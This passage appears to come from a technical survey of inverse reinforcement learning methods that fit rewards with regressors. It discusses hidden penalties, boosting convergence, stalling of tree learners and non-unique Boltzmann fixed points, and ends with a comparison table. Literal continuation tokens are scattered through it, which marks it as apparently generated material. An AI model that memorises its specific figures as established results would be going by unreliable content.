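A Gaussian process prior on the reward, with covariance (α/σ²)K, would impose this same penalty. GPIRL uses the same kind of prior explicitly. So if every state supplies a feature point and the kernel is fixed, GPIRL and Modular IRL with a Gaussian process have the same form of objective, apart from their models of the expert. GPIRL also learns the kernel, using a prior that keeps it from degenerating.

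Ridge regression behaves the same way. If it adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error, the alternation ends at a stationary point of L − (λ/2α)‖w‖².

The example with two exits shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the exits are uncorrelated under the kernel and the prior and noise variances are both 1, so that the fit halves every label. The table compares refitting the whole reward with adding a halved correction.

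| Update | Step size α | Final reward difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the reward | 0.2 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Refit the reward | 0.1 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Refit the reward | 0.01 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Add a correction | 0.1 or 0.01 | 0.77 | 80% |

Here a smaller step size leads to a worse answer, and more iterations don't help. A user would normally expect smaller steps to make an algorithm slower but more accurate.

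More data doesn't necessarily help either. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, g is ten times as large, so the likelihood has more weight relative to the penalty. But the user then has to divide α by about ten to keep the iterations stable, which makes the penalty ten times as strong. The product αg is unchanged, so the learner still chooses A 68% of the time. To avoid this, the user has to reduce σ² in proportion to α, which keeps the implied prior the same.

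If S isn't symmetric, the end point may not correspond to any penalty. For example, S can be asymmetric when the regression fits each state with the average label of its nearest neighbours, because one state can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. The alternation may still converge, but the result needn't maximise any objective.

### Adding corrections removes the penalty

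With the same S, the rule h ← h + αSg stops only when Sg = 0. If S is invertible, then g = 0 and the end point is a stationary point of the likelihood itself. Smoothing the corrections then changes the path and speed of the search, but not the points where it can stop.

When the regressor is a projection, such as least squares, the two rules are identical once h is in the hypothesis class. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L₂ Boosting* (Cornillon, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2008) points out that ordinary regression gains nothing from adding corrections in this case. After the first fit, the errors contain nothing that the same regressor can represent. IRL, however, gains from further rounds because each forward solve produces a new gradient.

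The behaviour of repeated corrections is easiest to see in regression with squared error. There the labels Y are known and each round fits the remaining errors. *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) gives the fitted values after m rounds as

[I − (I − S)ᵐ]Y.

If one fit reproduces a pattern in the labels at 50% of its size, two rounds reproduce it at 75%. If one fit reproduces a more irregular pattern at 5%, 10 rounds reproduce it at 40% and 100 rounds at 99%. The function learns the smooth patterns first but eventually matches every label, including its noise, so the user has to stop early.

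Cornillon and colleagues illustrate this with 50 noisy points on a wave and a smoother so strong that its first fit is almost flat. After 500 rounds the fit is very close to the true wave, but after 100,000 it is worse. A log-likelihood behaves roughly like a squared error near its maximum, so reward learning should follow a similar course, with the noise coming from the demonstrations. If an expert who chooses A with 80% probability happens to choose it 7 times out of 10, a long run will reproduce the 70%.

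Choosing when to stop is difficult to automate. *EarlyStopping* (2025), which describes a Python package for such decisions, compares two automatic rules for boosting on simulated signals. Both perform reasonably well, but neither is better on all the signals. For IRL, a simpler criterion is to stop when demonstrations held back from training become less likely.

The alternative is to run the algorithm to convergence and add a penalty to the objective. Biau and Cadre (2017), in *Optimization by gradient boosting*, prove that two common forms of gradient boosting converge if they run forever, using a squared penalty instead of early stopping. In the two-exit example, such a penalty would also keep the rewards from growing without limit when all ten demonstrations take A. Subtracting half the sum of squared rewards from the log-likelihood gives a final difference of 1.68, at which the agent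 takes A 95% of the time. Unlike the hidden penalty from refitting, this penalty doesn't depend on α.

### When a fitted correction makes things worse

To first order, adding αSg to the reward changes the likelihood by α gᵀSg, so the likelihood falls if the smoothed gradient Sg points away from the original gradient g. This can happen with some common smoothers. For example, suppose the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 along a row of states, and the smoother averages each state with its two neighbours. At a state with gradient 1, the fitted value is (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so the learner lowers a reward that it should raise.

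In the squared-error case, this multiplies the error by 4/3 in every round, or by about 18 over ten rounds. Cornillon and colleagues prove that repeated corrections converge if all the singular values of I − S are below 1. They also state that the corrections diverge if any singular value exceeds 1, but this is too strong for an asymmetric S, because divergence depends on the eigenvalues. In their simulation with averages over ten nearest neighbours, the fit diverges within a few rounds.

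Grubb and Bagnell (2011), in *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, turn the requirement on direction into a rate of convergence. They say that a regressor has edge c if, for every gradient it has to fit, some function in its class satisfies

‖g − f‖² ≤ (1 − c²)‖g‖².

So c² is the share of the gradient's squared length that the fit explains. Let κ be the ratio of the objective's smallest curvature to its largest. With a suitable step size, each round multiplies the remaining gap to the best value by at most 1 − c²κ.

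In the AND environment, a tree that separates the four combinations of red and striped explains 45% of the first gradient, while the linear fit explains 0.2%. If κ were 0.1 and these shares held in every round, the tree would need about 100 rounds to close 99% of the gap, and the linear learner would need about 21,000.

The shares don't stay constant. At the best linear reward, the gradient isn't zero but its linear fit is, so the edge is zero. The tree is limited too, because plain states on different routes have the same features, so any function of the features gives them the same value. The theorem measures progress towards the best possible reward table, so it applies only if the regressor can approximate every gradient that occurs. A user can get closer to this by giving the reward one unknown per combination of features instead of one per state. A tree with a leaf for every combination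 then has an edge of 1.

The objective also has to be smooth, but LEARCH's has kinks where two paths tie. Grubb and Bagnell show how kinks can prevent convergence with the objective 2|f(x₁)| + |f(x₂)|, where each correction can change f at only one of the two points. The slope is always steeper at x₁, so the algorithm always corrects f(x₁) and never f(x₂), however large the error there. To avoid this, they propose algorithms that fit modified gradients, and they prove that these algorithms converge for any convex objective.

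Their result doesn't automatically extend to LEARCH, because LEARCH updates the logarithm of the cost, and an objective that is convex in the cost needn't be convex in the cost's logarithm.

### Stalling

Modular IRL can also stop changing when the gradient is large and the features could explain it. In the two-exit example, the first reward step produces labels of 0 for the starting state, 0.54 for A and −0.54 for B. Suppose that every leaf must contain at least two examples, as in the default setting of Weka's tree learner. Three examples are too few for two such leaves, so the tree has a single leaf with the average label, 0, and every later round repeats the first.

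Adding corrections instead of refitting doesn't help, because the fitted correction is also zero. In Grubb and Bagnell's terms, the regressor has no edge on this gradient. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and distinct states doesn't stall this way, since its S is invertible and always passes on part of a nonzero gradient, but it has the weakness of the hidden penalty.

Fitting a tree without safeguards to the same labels can distinguish a stall from a real limit of the features. If that tree separates the labels, the safeguards caused the stall. If it also returns a constant, the states have identical features, and only a new feature can help.

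Increasing the step size α often has no effect. The rewards start at zero, so the first labels are αg, and doubling α doubles all of them. A tree learner that requires a minimum number of examples per leaf, or a minimum percentage reduction in variance, makes the same splits whatever the scale of the labels. A larger α helps only if the learner compares differences between labels with a fixed threshold.

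Taking several reward steps before each fit has a similar effect when α is small, because the proposed changes add up. With α = 0.1, A's label is 0.54 after the first step, 0.41 after the second and 0.39 after the third, so the extra steps don't increase the contrast. Each one also requires another forward solve with its derivatives. The longer the table changes without a fit, the more it reflects how close states are to the start rather than what they have in common.

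The algorithm could also save the part of the proposal that the tree discards and add it to the next set of labels. As long as the policy stays the same, this adds 0.54 to A's label each round, so the labels eventually pass any fixed threshold. If that took ten rounds, the rewards would jump to 5.4 and −5.4, a difference of 10.8 when 0.77 is enough. The algorithm would then need about 14 more rounds to bring them back.

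Weaker regularisation is the most direct solution, but it can overfit. The labels are exact derivatives of the likelihood, but they are still computed from a sample of demonstrations. If a tree separates states because of one accidental choice by the expert, that split may affect the rewards it predicts on a new map. Demonstrations from several maps, or held out from training, test a split better than the regressor's own safeguards, which don't account for how many demonstrations a label is based on.

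Warm starts, in which each fit begins from the previous function, suit neural networks best. If the steps are small enough, training from the old weights cannot increase the squared error, so the new network fits the labels at least as well as the old one and passes the check described earlier. For a tree, a warm start means keeping the old tests and updating the values in the leaves. This prevents abrupt changes but also preserves early mistakes, and a tree that starts with one leaf will always have one leaf unless the learner can add a test.

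### The forward solve may not settle

So far, g has been the gradient of a well-defined function. In Vroman's model, this depends on stopping value iteration after a fixed number of rounds, K, because the Boltzmann average does not guarantee a unique result.

Value iteration normally converges because each round shrinks the difference between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size. This works if the operation that combines returns into a value never magnifies differences. The maximum and the soft value of the maximum entropy model both have this property. The Boltzmann average doesn't, because raising the return of a bad action can lower the average.

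With two actions, the average can magnify differences by a factor of up to 1.20, whatever β is. Convergence to a single result is therefore certain for γ below 0.83, but the standard argument fails at Vroman's γ of 0.9. With four actions, the factor can reach at least 1.42, so the argument already fails at γ = 0.71.

The iteration may still converge in most cases when the convergence proof fails. Asadi and Littman ran it on 200 randomly generated MDPs. In 8 of them it didn't finish within 1,000 rounds, and 3 had more than one fixed point. In their two-state example, with γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55, some updates move the values away from both fixed points, and progress between the two is extremely slow. A learning algorithm that estimated the returns from noisy experience kept jumping between the two fixed points.

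*Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later proved that these fixed points correspond exactly to the stationary points of a policy gradient method with an entropy bonus. It also notes that having several fixed points doesn't necessarily prevent such methods from converging. For IRL, however, several fixed points mean that the same reward can lead to two different predicted policies, each consistent with its own values.

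If the learner ran value iteration until the values settled, a tiny change in the reward could switch it from one policy to the other, causing a jump in the likelihood that the gradient would not predict. With a fixed K and a fixed starting point, the likelihood is a smooth function of the reward, and Vroman's recursion computes its exact gradient. The likelihood can still be very steep. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the usual bound on the derivatives grows by about 28% per round, or a factor of 40 over 15 rounds. A larger K may therefore require a smaller α.

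Asadi and Littman suggest using their alternative average, mellowmax, for IRL, and name MLIRL among the methods that might benefit. Mellowmax is the soft value minus a constant that depends only on the number of actions. If every state has the same number of actions, this constant shifts every return by the same amount. Using mellowmax and an ordinary Boltzmann policy with the same β would therefore turn Vroman's model of the expert into the maximum entropy model. Asadi and Littman instead pair mellowmax with a policy that adjusts β in each state. GPIRL and deep maximum entropy IRL already use the soft value, so their forward solves have a unique result.

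### The six methods compared

In the next table, CSI represents the methods that use classification and have no reward loop. Each guarantee holds under the conditions given for its method, and none ensures that the learner recovers the expert's true reward.

| Method | Reward step | Fitting step | Regressor | Forward solves | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular IRL | Likelihood gradient for each state's reward | Refit the whole reward | Any | K rounds of value iteration, with derivatives, per iteration | Zero expected gradient at the expert's policy; rising likelihood with exact linear least squares and small α | Stalls when a cautious regressor has few states |
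| LEARCH | Visits on the planned path minus the expert's | Fit a correction and add it to the log cost | Any | One planner run per map and round | The exact update has a positive inner product with the negative gradient | A step can raise the objective at a kink or after a poor fit |
| FIRL | Quadratic program for a full reward table | Regrow the tree | Regression tree | None, but one program over all states per round | With deterministic actions and demonstrations that stay in visited states, each table explains every recorded choice | No solution if the expert's choices conflict |
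| GPIRL | Gradient of one joint objective | None; the rewards and kernel change together | Gaussian process | One per evaluation of the objective | At best a local maximum | No better than random on Vroman's XOR task |
| Deep maximum entropy IRL | Expert's visits minus expected visits | One network update | Neural network | One per update, or a partial one in the single-loop version | Single-loop version approaches a stationary point if the reward is smooth | Needs more demonstrations than GPIRL on Objectworld |
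| CSI | Labels computed from a classifier's scores | One regression | Any | None | The expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward | Needs heuristics when the data contain only the expert's actions |
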